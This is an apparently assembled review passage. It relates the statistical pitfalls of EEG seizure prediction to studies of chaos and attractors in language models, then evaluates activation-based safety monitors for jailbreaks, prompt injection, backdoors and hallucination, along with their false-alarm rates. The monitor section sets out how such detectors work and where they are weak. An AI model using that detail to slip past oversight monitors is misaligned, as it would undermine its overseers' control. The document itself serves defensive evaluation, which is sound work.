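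In *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, Theiler and Rapp (1996) reanalysed single-channel recordings from healthy people that had earlier suggested low-dimensional behaviour. They concluded that the low dimension was probably an artifact of autocorrelation, because the original analysts had sampled the voltage so often that many pairs of points were close only because they were recorded at nearly the same time.

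An early round of the re-examination covered 220 signals from adults who were resting or doing mental arithmetic. The team made 39 phase-randomised surrogates of each signal, then analysed each signal and its surrogates with six embeddings. This required 220 × 40 × 6 = 52,800 estimates of dimension, a great deal of computing for the time.

Theiler and Rapp rejected low-dimensional chaos in these recordings but found weak evidence of nonlinearity, which does not by itself imply chaos. Recordings made during seizures differ from linear noise much more clearly than recordings from healthy people do. Seizures therefore appeared to involve a change in the brain's dynamics, and researchers hoped to detect the start of that change before the seizure began.

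### Early claims that seizures were predictable

Almost 1% of people have epilepsy, and drugs do not control the seizures in about 30% of them. Many patients spend less than 1% of their time in seizures, as *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* explains, but not knowing when the next one will come affects the rest of their waking lives. Informal evidence suggested that a warning might be possible. Some patients notice symptoms before a seizure, and in one group of 22 dogs trained to respond to seizures, 13 gave some alert an average of 31 minutes early.

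Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction*, describe the design that most prediction systems share. Software slides a window along the EEG, computes a measure in each window, such as the correlation dimension or the largest Lyapunov exponent, and raises an alarm when the measure crosses a threshold. The alarm counts as correct if a seizure follows within a set time. A delay-embedding monitor has the same design, with activations in place of voltages and unsafe behaviour in place of seizures.

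The first results on predicting epileptic seizures were encouraging. *Predicting Epileptic Seizures in Advance* credits Leonidas Iasemidis and colleagues with finding, from Lyapunov exponents, that chaotic behaviour in recordings from inside the skull decreased before a seizure. Michel Le Van Quyen and colleagues compared the dynamics before seizures with those in quiet periods and found that an index of their similarity tended to fall. Toma reported in *Anticipation of epileptic seizures* that Le Van Quyen's group analysed 26 recordings in 2001 and suggested that doctors might be able to predict seizures from the EEG. Brian Litt and colleagues studied five patients over several days and found changes at 7 hours, at 2 hours and at 50 minutes before seizures.

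*Prediction of epileptic seizures* (2002), a review in *The Lancet Neurology*, described mounting evidence that seizures develop over minutes to hours. For almost 40 years, neuroscientists had thought that they began a few seconds before the attack.

The evidence that the correlation dimension changes consistently before a seizure was weaker. *Automatic Epileptic Seizure Detection Using Scalp EEG and Advanced Artificial Intelligence Techniques* describes a study that combined the dimension with five other features and reported a sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 97%. The dimension alone fell before 44.9% of the seizures and rose before another 44.9%. Counting changes in either direction makes it appear to precede about nine seizures in ten, but an alarm needs a rule chosen in advance, and a rule that looked for a fall would have missed more than half of the seizures. The changes were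 also stronger in electrodes far from where the seizures began than in those nearby.

Some apparent changes in dynamics may have been changes in the size of the signal. Suppose a monitor tracks the share of pairs of delay vectors that are closer together than a fixed distance r. If the attractor has dimension 2 and the voltage swings double, every distance doubles and the share of close pairs falls to a quarter of its previous value, although the attractor's shape is unchanged. Surrogate tests published in 2003 supported this explanation for one such measure, whose decrease before and during seizures could reflect a rise in variance, which is much easier to compute.

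### Testing the predictions against chance

A predictor that knows nothing still gets some seizures right. If alarms occur at random at an average rate of f per hour, and any alarm in the w hours before a seizure counts as correct, then the expected sensitivity is

1 − e^(−fw)

If alarms occur at random, once every six hours on average, the chance that at least one falls within a four-hour window is 49%. For a half-hour window, it is 8%. A sensitivity means little without the alarm rate and the window length, because a long window can make a useless measure look promising.

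Andrzejak, Kreuz and colleagues (2003), in *Put your seizure prediction statistics to the test*, noted that no seizure prediction study they knew of had tested its performance against a null hypothesis. They proposed keeping the EEG measure as it is and moving the seizures to random times in the quiet periods, while preserving the number of seizures and the distribution of intervals between them. If the measure changes before seizures, it should score higher with the true times than with the false ones.

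Andrzejak and colleagues tested a nonlinear measure on intracranial recordings from patients with temporal lobe epilepsy. The measure scored well with the true seizure times, but its score was well within the range of scores from 19 sets of random times. They concluded that the score was no evidence of a pre-seizure state, but did not conclude that seizures are unpredictable.

Kreuz, Andrzejak and colleagues (2004), in *Measure profile surrogates*, instead kept the seizure times and randomised the measure, preserving its distribution and autocorrelation. This tests whether any slowly varying curve would have performed as well.

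Also in 2003, Ying-Cheng Lai and colleagues challenged the use of Lyapunov exponents to predict seizures. Using simulations of a standard chaotic system, they showed that an exponent estimated from a short window fluctuates even when the system has not changed, and that measurement noise distorts it further. A drop in the exponent before a seizure has to stand out from both effects, a difficulty they illustrated with a recording from one patient. *Comment on "Inability of Lyapunov exponents to predict epileptic seizures"* (Iasemidis, Tsakalis and colleagues, 2005) disputed their conclusion, and Lai's team replied. Whether Lyapunov exponents can predict seizures is therefore disputed, though the burden of proof lay with those proposing the alarm.

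A broader comparison, *On the predictability of epileptic seizures* (2005), found that many measures from earlier studies did not perform significantly. However, measures that compare two electrodes showed significant changes at least four hours before seizures, and the study concluded that a pre-seizure state exists. Linear measures did at least as well as nonlinear ones. If this is right, the EEG contains some warning of a seizure that can be detected without chaos theory.

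In 2007 Florian Mormann and colleagues reviewed research on seizure prediction. Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues write in *Seizure prediction* that Mormann's team judged the literature to allow "no definite conclusion" on whether algorithms could predict seizures prospectively. The team had found basic flaws in the methods behind claims of better-than-chance performance, and stricter tests had not confirmed those claims. According to Kuhlmann and colleagues, studies that used short or selected recordings generally reported higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms than studies that used larger data sets. They attribute this partly to testing algorithms on the same data used to develop them, and partly to choosing which seizure-free periods to include.

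Two prediction contests, in 2007 and 2009, gave every entrant the same continuous recordings from three patients and kept some data back for testing. There were fewer than ten entrants, and none did better than chance.

An algorithm can beat a test against chance without being able to predict seizures. Andrzejak and colleagues (2009) showed that tests that use a common formula for chance performance can reject the null hypothesis too often when alarms are far apart. A seizure also changes the EEG for some time afterwards. A measure that responds to these changes will raise alarms at regular times after each seizure, and if seizures come in clusters, some of those alarms will fall just before the next one. To allow for this, the analyst can randomise the alarm times while keeping their typical timing after a seizure. Andrzejak and colleagues wrote that the early results "could not be substantiated".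 Several algorithms had beaten simpler tests by 2009, and the paper left open whether they could predict seizures or had only been tested against the wrong null hypothesis.

### What has since worked

One device has since predicted seizures in people prospectively, using an algorithm fixed before the seizures happened. Kuhlmann and colleagues describe a trial in which surgeons implanted electrodes in 15 patients, and a hand-held unit displayed a light for high, moderate or low risk. Eleven patients completed the first phase, in which the device only recorded. Nine of them had enough seizures for the investigators to develop and assess an algorithm for each patient, which then ran in real time for four months.

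| Patients | Seizures predicted | Time under a high-risk warning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86% of 13 | 27% |
| Second | 100% of 3 | 31% |
| Third | 100% of 3 | 3% |
| Other six | 54% to 71% | 15% to 41% |

Prediction was better than chance for all nine patients. A warning light that was on at random 27% of the time would catch three or four of the first patient's 13 seizures on average, and the device caught about 11. The second patient's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a light that was on at random 31% of the time would catch all three seizures with a probability of 0.31³, or 3%. For the third patient, the corresponding probability is about 1 in 37,000. These calculations treat the seizures as independent, so three seizures in a cluster would be weaker evidence than three separate ones.

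The device's results do not show that the brain has a low-dimensional attractor. They consist of the number of seizures it caught and the time patients spent under warning, and neither depends on such an attractor. Later analysis of the trial found that prediction worked better for patients whose EEG spikes (brief sharp waves) became more frequent before seizures, and spikes can be counted without delay vectors. *Seizure forecasting*, by Baud, Proix and colleagues, attributes the field's recent acceleration to trials of long-term implants and to the discovery that seizures follow cycles.

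Machine-learning contests support the same conclusion. In 2014 and 2016, more than 1,200 participants competed to tell ten-minute segments recorded before seizures from segments recorded in quiet periods. The winning entry in 2014 combined several machine-learning algorithms and had an area under the curve of 0.84, which is the probability that a randomly chosen pre-seizure segment scores higher than a randomly chosen quiet one. Guessing gives 0.5. The figure dropped by only 8% on a much larger data set. The best entry in 2016 scored 0.81 on three patients whom the organisers had picked because earlier methods did badly on them. Since the segments were not continuous, these scores do not give the number of false alarms per day.

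Klaus Lehnertz, who has worked on seizure prediction for decades, still thinks the field is too optimistic. In *Seizure prediction*, he complains of "blind applications" of many techniques and remarks, "try sufficiently many and one will be significant". Researchers also continue to propose methods based on dynamical states. For example, *Physics-informed graph neural networks for robust cross-patient epileptic seizure prediction* looks for chimera states, in which part of a network is synchronised and the rest is not.

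### The same errors in token data

A probe's score that follows the topic of a conversation may drift slowly, much like a random walk. Its delay vectors would then give a dimension near 2 whether the answer was honest or deceptive. One check is to difference the readings, as navi-SAD does, and estimate the dimension again. Differencing lowers the spectral exponent a by 2 at low frequencies, which moves noise with a between 1 and 3 out of the range that produces a false dimension. For an autonomous system on an attractor, the difference is another smooth observable, so the dimension should stay the same. But differencing also magnifies measurement noise, so a dimension that disappears afterwards may have been genuine.

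Engineers often smooth a noisy score before setting a threshold on it. If a monitor averages a probe's score over the last 50 tokens, a 2,000-token answer still has 2,000 readings, but only about 40 are independent. The interpolated sediment core had the same problem. With 40 independent readings, the Eckmann and Ruelle limit is 3.2, so an estimated dimension of 3 would mean almost nothing.

Jumps are common in text too. A model may switch between prose and code about every hundred tokens, and each switch may shift the observable by much more than it varies within prose or code. Provenzale and colleagues got a dimension of 2.7 from data with jumps about that far apart. The analyst can subtract the prose average from the prose readings and the code average from the code readings, then check whether the low dimension remains.

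On an attractor of dimension 6, a 10% increase in the spread of the readings cuts the share of pairs of points within a fixed distance by 44%. A monitor that tracks this share could therefore raise an alarm just because the activations got slightly larger. Dividing the readings in each window by their standard deviation prevents this. The comparison should also include an alarm based on the standard deviation alone, since it may predict failures just as well.

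Generous scoring can make random alarms look predictive. If a monitor raises alarms at random, on average one every 500 tokens, and its designer counts any alarm in the 300 tokens before a fabricated claim as correct, it will appear to predict 45% of the fabrications. Rescoring the monitor with the fabrications moved to random positions in ordinary text, as Andrzejak and colleagues did with seizures, shows how much of the score is due to chance.

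Fabrications may cluster, as seizures do. If an answer with one invented citation usually contains several, a monitor that reacts to the first will seem to predict the second. It may still be useful for stopping the answer early, but it has detected a failure rather than predicted one. Scoring only the first fabrication in each answer distinguishes prediction from detection.

Someone testing a monitor might compare deceptive answers with short, clean answers from a benchmark. Real traffic also contains tables, long quotations, repeated phrases and abrupt changes of subject, any of which can change a dimension estimate. A false-alarm rate measured on the clean answers can therefore be too low, as can one measured on hand-picked quiet periods in an EEG. Continuous logs from ordinary use give a more realistic rate, and they are much easier to collect than months of intracranial recordings from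 a patient.

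## Reports of chaos and attractors in language models

Since late 2025, three studies have applied nonlinear dynamics to language models, each to a different kind of system. Jaca and colleagues slightly changed the prompt of a model that decodes greedily and reported signs of chaos. Du and Tanaka-Ishii measured a correlation dimension of about 6.5 while models read long articles. Jones fed a model's averaged output back into it, found chaos, and proved that some stable cycles exist. Jones's feedback loop is the only one of these systems with a smooth update rule and a state of fixed size. It provides by far the best evidence for attractors, but it is also the least like the way most people use language models.

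### Small changes to a prompt

Jaca and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. They added a random vector to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, generated text with greedy decoding, and repeated this with other random vectors. They then measured the distance between pairs of runs at each token, averaging over 16 tokens to reduce noise. They kept the size of the added vector between 0.00025 and 0.0005 because a smaller one would disappear in the 16-bit rounding and a larger one could change the first token of the answer.

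In about 90% of the pairs, both runs began by producing the same tokens. While the tokens matched, the distance between the runs' hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank, which corresponds to a negative Lyapunov exponent. The distance jumped once the tokens differed. Exponential curves generally fitted this pattern poorly, so the team also recorded how many tokens the runs produced before they first differed.

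Near-ties between tokens could produce this pattern without chaos. Suppose the perturbation can reverse the order of the two leading tokens only when their logits are within 0.001 of each other, and they are that close at one token in a thousand. The runs stay together for about 1,000 tokens on average. Halving the perturbation halves the largest gap it can reverse. Gaps that small are about half as common, so the runs stay together for about 2,000 tokens. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.1 per token, halving the perturbation would delay the separation by only about seven tokens. An engineer could tell the two cases apart by repeating the experiment in 64-bit arithmetic with perturbations that differ by factors of thousands.

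Another of the team's experiments is also evidence against chaos. When they limited attention to a fixed number of recent tokens, runs with intermediate window sizes never separated, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window while the generated tokens were still identical. In a chaotic system, a small difference between states keeps growing after its cause is gone. With full attention, the altered prompt stays in the cache and affects every later token, so the perturbation acts more like a small permanent change to the model's settings than like a different starting state.

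Jaca and colleagues also measured how much each part of a layer can stretch a small disturbance. The largest stretch factor was above 1 for both attention and the feed-forward computation, while normalisation counteracted the growth. Within a single step, a disturbance grew over the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. But a stretch factor above 1 is weak evidence of chaos, because successive steps stretch different directions. In one of the stable cycles in Jones's study, each of the eight steps stretches some direction by a factor of between 1.2 and 21, but over the whole cycle every small disturbance shrinks to less than two thirds of its original size.

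Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, had earlier based a claim of chaos on growth across layers. If a disturbance has size δ(m) at layer m and δ(n) at layer n, their "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" is

λ = ln(δ(n)/δ(m)) / (n − m)

They acknowledge that every layer has its own map and that the number of layers is finite, so this is not the usual exponent. In the 40-layer model they studied, the hidden states also grew by about 8% per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. A disturbance that stayed at exactly 1% of the hidden state's size would therefore have an exponent of about +0.075 without growing relative to the hidden state.

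Li and colleagues also set the smallest 5% of activations to zero in every layer, and the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions. But the intervention alters the computation at every layer, so it measures how well the model tolerates damage.

### Plots from a single run

The rest of the evidence from Jaca and colleagues comes from plots of individual runs. A recurrence plot is a grid with a dot at position (i, j) if the hidden states at tokens i and j are close. Short diagonal lines mean that the hidden states of two passages stay close for a few tokens and then separate, as trajectories on the Lorenz attractor do. The team found many such lines in the last layer and few in the first.

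Repeated wording would also produce diagonal lines. If a model writes the same ten tokens in two places, its hidden states will probably be similar throughout both passages and diverge once the wording differs. The team noticed stripes and grids in some plots and traced them to numbered suggestions and repeated templates in the model's output.

For the correlation dimension, they compared hidden states from the first and last layers with random vectors. The first layer looked much like the random vectors, while the last layer showed scaling that they considered consistent with low-dimensional deterministic chaos. They report no surrogate test in the main text or appendices. Random vectors have no grammar or repeated words, so almost any text would differ from them. Shuffled or n-gram text run through the same model would be a fairer comparison.

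A dimension lower than that of random vectors doesn't show that a system has dynamics, let alone chaotic dynamics. One of the appendices estimates the dimension of the model's table of about 150,000 token embeddings and finds a value far below that of random vectors, even though the table is a fixed list with no order in time.

The plots also cannot show whether a pattern comes from the model's own dynamics or from the structure of the text. Feeding a greedily decoded answer back to the model as fixed text would give the same recurrence plot and dimension, even though the model would then be driven by the tokens instead of generating them.

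Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted the scaling in the last layer but hardly changed the first layer. The team concludes that random token choices suppress the chaos. But sampling also produces a different text, and greedy text is often more repetitive, which could lower the dimension by itself. Even if the team is right, models that sample their answers at such temperatures would lack the structure.

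Jaca and colleagues say that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent and that the dimension depends on how one measures distance. They recommend using both quantities to compare layers and decoding settings rather than treating them as precise properties of the model. Their trajectories come from a single model.

The study does not test the prediction claim, because it does not try to predict errors or bad behaviour. It gives a little indirect support to the reconstruction claim, since distances between windows of hidden states were less noisy than distances between single states, but it did not check whether similar windows came from similar full states. It also shows that tiny changes can alter a greedily decoded answer, but this is not evidence for a low-dimensional attractor.

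### A dimension for text as a model reads it

Each of Du and Tanaka-Ishii's log-probability vectors has about 100,000 entries. If the vectors at two positions are close, the model predicts similar continuations, so a writer could in theory skip the text between them without much effect on what follows.

On the 60 longest articles in a philosophy encyclopedia, the average dimension was 6.3 for two Qwen2.5 models and 6.6 for Falcon3-10B. Books in seven other languages averaged between 5.4 and 6.4, and source code in three programming languages averaged about 5. Compressing one model's weights to 4 bits changed an article's dimension by only 0.14 on average. The measure is therefore fairly consistent, though it is unclear what it measures.

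Each article supplied 20,000 tokens, for which the Eckmann and Ruelle limit is 8.6. A dimension of 6.5 is below this limit, but the limit assumes a straight stretch that covers a factor of ten in distance. Du and Tanaka-Ishii fit the slope between the 10 closest pairs and roughly the 10,000 closest. At a slope of 6.5, this thousandfold range in the number of pairs covers a factor of only 1000^(1/6.5), or about 2.9, in distance, so the estimate is weak evidence of a low dimension. The values above 10 for shuffled text are best read as too high to measure.

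The fit also depends on only 10,000 pairs, or one in 20,000 of the total. If a five-token phrase occurs 50 times in an article, that phrase alone can supply up to 6,125 close pairs. Removing repeated phrases and citations would show how much of the dimension comes from them.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii also joined three or five successive vectors into longer delay vectors. They concluded that a single vector contains much information about how the text will develop, because the slopes hardly changed at small distances. Repeated phrases could also leave the slopes nearly unchanged, because several successive vectors would then be close together.

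A delay-embedding monitor needs a different test. Each vector already has far more than 13 coordinates, twice the attractor's dimension of 6.5, so an embedding would not require any delays. A monitor that records one number per token would need at least 14 delays for an attractor of that dimension, and its designer would have to check that the delay vectors give the same dimension as the full vectors. Du and Tanaka-Ishii warn that noise often overwhelms delay vectors in systems as complex and random as language models.

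The measure also differs from an attractor's dimension on the simplest texts. A system that alternates exactly between two states has dimension 0. When the models read the characters "01" repeatedly, the measured dimension was 2.17, and the average over 12 such patterns was 1.83. Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare a value near 2 to a random walk. The nonzero values may arise because the probabilities drift slowly as the context grows, even though the text keeps repeating.

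The dimension can still be useful as a feature. To test it on bad text, Du and Tanaka-Ishii used GPT-4o to generate normal, bland and incoherent responses to 20 generic prompts. They made repetitive responses by repeating the first sentence of normal ones, then ran all the responses through Falcon3-10B.

| Text | Mean correlation dimension | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
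| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text. It fell for bland and repetitive text but rose for incoherent text, whereas the dimension fell for all three, so an alarm based on dimension would need only one threshold. The differences were statistically significant. The p-value for repetitive text is the smallest possible in a one-sided test with 20 prompts, so repetitive text had a lower dimension for every prompt.

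The "normal" responses were unusual, though, because GPT-4o's instructions for them asked for vivid imagery, original metaphors and surprising details, even for prompts such as "Summarize the core principles of quality assurance". A sensible answer to that prompt might look more like the bland text. A designer would have to measure the dimension on ordinary answers of the same length before using it as an alarm. The encyclopedia articles cannot serve as the baseline, because even the normal responses scored well below them.

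The link to hallucination is weaker. Du and Tanaka-Ishii noticed that the dimension of one article, on process theism, varied sharply across seven models. The article contains a long list of obscure philosophers, so they asked each model to continue the list. They classified Falcon3-7B and Falcon3-10B, with dimensions of 6.68 and 8.49, as recalling names, and the other five models, with dimensions between 3.14 and 4.42, as hallucinating.

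The two groups differed less than these labels suggest. In the continuations that Du and Tanaka-Ishii print, Falcon3-10B gave five correct names out of nine and Falcon3-7B gave three out of seven. Qwen2.5-32B, which they classed as hallucinating, gave two out of nine. If dimension were unrelated to recall, the two successful models would still have the two highest dimensions one time in 21. The models also come from only two families, and Du and Tanaka-Ishii picked this article because it had the largest disagreement of the 60. The result suggests a hypothesis to test on other articles. They measured the dimension while the models read the article, so they did not directly test whether it would flag a false name as a model writes it.

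The study therefore gives some support to the prediction claim for poor writing, but very little for hallucination. In a separate test, eight models extended random lists of names, and the dimension of the results had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the models' scores on a benchmark of long-text generation. The study does not establish the reconstruction or attractor claims, but a text-quality alarm doesn't depend on either.

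### Feeding a model its own output

A model that repeatedly processes its own output is closer to an autonomous system. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model paraphrases a text, then paraphrases the result, and so on, the outputs tend to settle into stable cycles instead of continuing to vary in wording. The state here is the whole text and each paraphrase is one step, so the result does not show that the activations have an attractor during an ordinary answer.

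The way an experimenter builds such a loop can also produce the result. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes a phase transition, a sudden change in behaviour, at a critical temperature measured to three decimal places. The transition was entirely reproducible, but it was caused by the loop's construction rather than the model. The same instrument also detected a change during training that did come from the model. The paper recommends changing either the model or the loop's construction while keeping the other fixed, and checking which measurements change.

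Jones's loop keeps the prompt fixed and overwrites a single vector x at each step. The new value, called the soft token, is the average of the token embeddings e, weighted by the next-token probabilities p:

F(x) = Σ p(k) · e(k)

If two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1 and the second has a probability of 0.3, the soft token is 0.3. The rule is smooth for the ordinary dense models in the study.

Jones varied the temperature T and also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its hidden states at a middle layer. The formula for how a small difference in x changes in one step is exact. When the model uses the same embeddings for its input and output, it is

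DF(x) = (1/T) · Cov(e) · J(x)

J(x) measures how strongly the model's final hidden state responds to x, and Cov(e) is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities. With two tokens at embeddings 0 and 1, the covariance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. If J = 6 and T = 1, a difference grows by a factor of 1.5 when each token has probability 0.5, but shrinks to 6% of its size when one has probability 0.99. Chaos therefore requires more than one token to have substantial probability. In four long scans without steering, it appeared only at temperatures between about 0.63 and 1.9.

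An exact derivative removes the need to search a recorded series for close pairs of states. Jones estimated most exponents by running a second copy of the loop from a slightly different state, and checked a sample of those estimates against the derivative.

For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Jones divided one region of temperatures and steering strengths into 262,144 cells and ran the loop in each. In 30% of them, nearby states separated and the loop had no detectable cycle. Of 192 such cells chosen at random, 74% still had not settled into a cycle after 100,000 steps, and the rest had looked chaotic only at first. Jones chose this region after seeing earlier scans. Over a much wider range of settings, 7% of the cells were chaotic.

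Jones also varied the model and the construction, and found that 11 of 14 dense models had chaotic settings at some temperature without steering. Steering in random directions caused about as much chaos as steering towards philosophy, and even a prompt consisting of one random vector gave chaos in 8% to 10% of cells. Which settings were chaotic changed considerably with the prompt. Chaos is therefore common in this kind of loop and is not a sign of any particular thought or intention. The model still matters, because Jones proves that the loop could neither cycle nor behave chaotically if the input went straight to the output in a model with shared embeddings.

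### Forecasts, proofs and rounding errors

Jones tested the theory of the loop by making forecasts in advance. At certain settings, a stable cycle meets an unstable one and both disappear. The loop then moves very slowly through the region where they used to be. Close to that point, the position u along the slow direction changes at each pass according to

u′ = u + aε + bu²

where ε is the distance from the setting at which the cycles vanish. Jones calculated a and b from the model's derivatives, without fitting them to any observed path. At four such points that had played no part in developing the method, the forecasts came within one pass of the measured time in 42 of 48 cases. The six misses were all at one point, where the loop crossed the region 3% to 5% faster than predicted. Jones fixed two kinds of forecast in advance and changed the primary one after the first 24 cases. Using the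 primary forecast each time gives 41 of 48, which is almost as good.

Jones also proved that three stable cycles exist, using arithmetic that strictly bounds every rounding error. One has eight steps. The other two have two and three steps and exist at the same settings, so the starting state can determine which text the model repeats. The proofs cover the full transformer with its stored weights, but the evidence for the chaotic attractors comes only from long simulations.

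Chaotic loops are harder to reproduce than periodic ones. Jones ran 192 loops of each kind twice, changing only how the software grouped them into batches, which alters the rounding. By the end, the text differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. With an exponent of 0.3 per step, a rounding difference of 10^−16 grows to 1% after about 107 steps.

These runs used 64-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, both kinds of loop separated within one or two steps in almost every case, so an engineer can't identify chaos just by checking whether two ordinary runs agree.

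The study supports the attractor claim well for this loop. At one chaotic setting, the two largest Lyapunov exponents were 0.274 and −1.052, which gives an estimated dimension of 1 + 0.274/1.052, or 1.26, in a 896-dimensional space. The correlation integral had no straight section, so it could not be used to estimate a dimension, even though the estimate from the exponents was low. A failed dimension estimate therefore does not rule out a low-dimensional attractor.

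Jones also built delay vectors for the loop from a single observable, the logarithm of the highest next-token probability. With three delays, 3.4% of nearest neighbours were false. The Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli theorem would also suggest three delays for a dimension of 1.26. This is encouraging for the reconstruction claim, although the observable is not smooth where two tokens tie for first place. Comparing the reconstruction directly with the saved states would be a stronger test.

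Jones's results do not support the prediction claim. Jones asked Qwen2.5-7B to multiply two-digit numbers in the ordinary way, sampling its answers to 4,000 problems. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts that made the feedback loop chaotic, but the difference disappeared after Jones accounted for problem difficulty. The study did not test any safety property, and Jones writes that "dynamical instability is neither misalignment nor evidence of it".

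### Repeating text with a chaotic state

In some of Jones's loops, the text repeats exactly while the state behind it is chaotic. The text shows only the most probable token at each step, but the loop feeds back an average over all tokens. If the leading token has a probability of 40% on one pass and 42% on the next, the model receives a different vector even though the printed token is the same.

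In the clearest example, the same seven tokens repeated for all 2,000 recorded steps, and the Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step. At the last position of each repetition, the probability of the winning token varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without settling into a pattern. A plot of each value against the one seven steps earlier formed a single smooth hump, as it would for a simple chaotic map. Along one line of settings, the text repeated exactly in 65 of 182 chaotic loops.

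Ordinary greedy decoding can't hide chaos like this, because it feeds back only the chosen token, so the text still determines the activations.

Sampling would usually break the repetition. In Jones's example, the most likely token at the last position has a probability of about 25%, so a sampler would choose a different token there about three times in four. Jones also tried replacing the exact average with an average of a few randomly drawn tokens. Using eight draws shortened the slow, almost periodic stretches near one of the vanished cycles from an average of 120 steps to about 8, and with single draws these stretches became rare.

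When a model feeds back continuous vectors, a monitor that reads only the most probable tokens could misclassify a chaotic state as a simple loop, so the monitor should also read the vectors.

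## Testing the alarm as a safety monitor

The prediction claim needs its own tests, whether or not the geometry behind the alarm is sound. Because navi-SAD does not raise alarms, the best guide to how a delay-embedding alarm might perform is related monitors that follow a model's activations across tokens or layers. None of the five described here uses delay vectors, but a delay-embedding monitor would have to pass the same tests.

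### Five monitors that follow activations

**TrajGuard** looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, first recorded hidden states for 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions and fitted a bell-shaped cloud to each group. While the model writes, the monitor computes

r(t) = distance to the benign cloud − distance to the harmful cloud

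Each distance accounts for how widely the cloud spreads in that direction. The monitor averages r over eight tokens and eight layers, smooths the result, and triggers when the smoothed value stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. A language model then reads the prompt and the unfinished answer and decides whether to stop generation. Across 12 kinds of jailbreak and four models, about 5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 65% without a defence.

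**Probe trajectories** follow a probe's score through the prompt and the model's written reasoning. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses them to predict whether the final response will be harmful, or whether the answer to a mathematics problem will be wrong. At each token, the probe uses the largest value that each of its internal features has reached so far. The monitor reduces the resulting curve to 55 numbers, such as its mean and slope, and passes them to a classifier.

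**The PCA-HMM** reads the prompt before the model starts to answer. In *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026), it reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers, with one hidden Markov model fitted to harmful prompts and another to benign ones. The score of a prompt with T tokens is

(1/T) · [ln p(tokens | harmful) − ln p(tokens | benign)]

where "tokens" stands for the sequence of reduced hidden states. Doda presents it as a way to diagnose the failures of other probes and not as a monitor ready for use.

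**EigenTrack** (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) is a hallucination detector. It stacks the activations for the last N tokens into a matrix and measures how their variance is spread over different directions. A small recurrent network takes 22 such measurements from each N-token window as input.

**Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF)** aims to detect jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes) and backdoors (trained-in behaviour that a hidden trigger switches on). It examines only the last token of the prompt. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) subtract each layer's hidden state from the next layer's and measure how unusual the differences are compared with 200 clean examples.

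| Monitor | Input to the alarm | Use of order in time | When it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajGuard | Distances to two clouds, averaged over 8 tokens | Whether the score stays high | During the answer |
| Probe trajectories | 55 features of a probe's score | Some of the features | During the reasoning |
| PCA-HMM | Sequence of reduced hidden states | Moves between two hidden states | Before the answer |
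| EigenTrack | Spread of variance in a window | Changes from window to window | During the answer |
| LCF | Differences between layers | None | Before the answer |

### How many alarms are correct

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of the bad answers and flags 1% of the good ones. In a million answers there are 100 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

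95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, finding those 95 answers takes about 336 hours. Catching all 100 bad answers would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to 49%. The original monitor would also reach 49% where one answer in 100 is bad, such as in traffic from accounts already under suspicion.

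The designer should decide how many false alarms the operator can handle, set the threshold on one set of good answers, and report the detection rate at that threshold on a separate set of answers. Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random bad answer scores higher than a random good one. A high AUROC can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates. If the scores of good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of bad answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 8% at a rate of 0.01%.

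Chrabąszcz and colleagues report detection rates for a difficult group, 508 harmful responses that followed safe-looking reasoning. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe's final score caught 38.4% of them and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.22).

Low false-alarm rates also take a lot of data to establish. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n good answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. TrajGuard's tests include 250 questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, that resemble harmful ones. Raising no false alarms on those 250 questions would rule out only rates above 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 good answers with no false alarms.

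False positives should be counted per answer, not per token, because a monitor that checks every token has many chances to be wrong. With a 0.01% error rate per token and independent errors, it would flag about 5% of good 500-token answers. TrajGuard sets its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign text. Even so, when Liu and colleagues removed the language model that checks each trigger, the false-positive rate on harmless prompts was 18.4 percentage points higher than the undefended model's. With the check, it was 1 point higher.

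Adding a second monitor can greatly reduce false alarms. If two monitors each catch 95% of bad answers and flag 1% of good ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both to fire leaves about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones per million answers. In practice their errors will probably overlap, since harmless text that resembles harmful text can trigger both.

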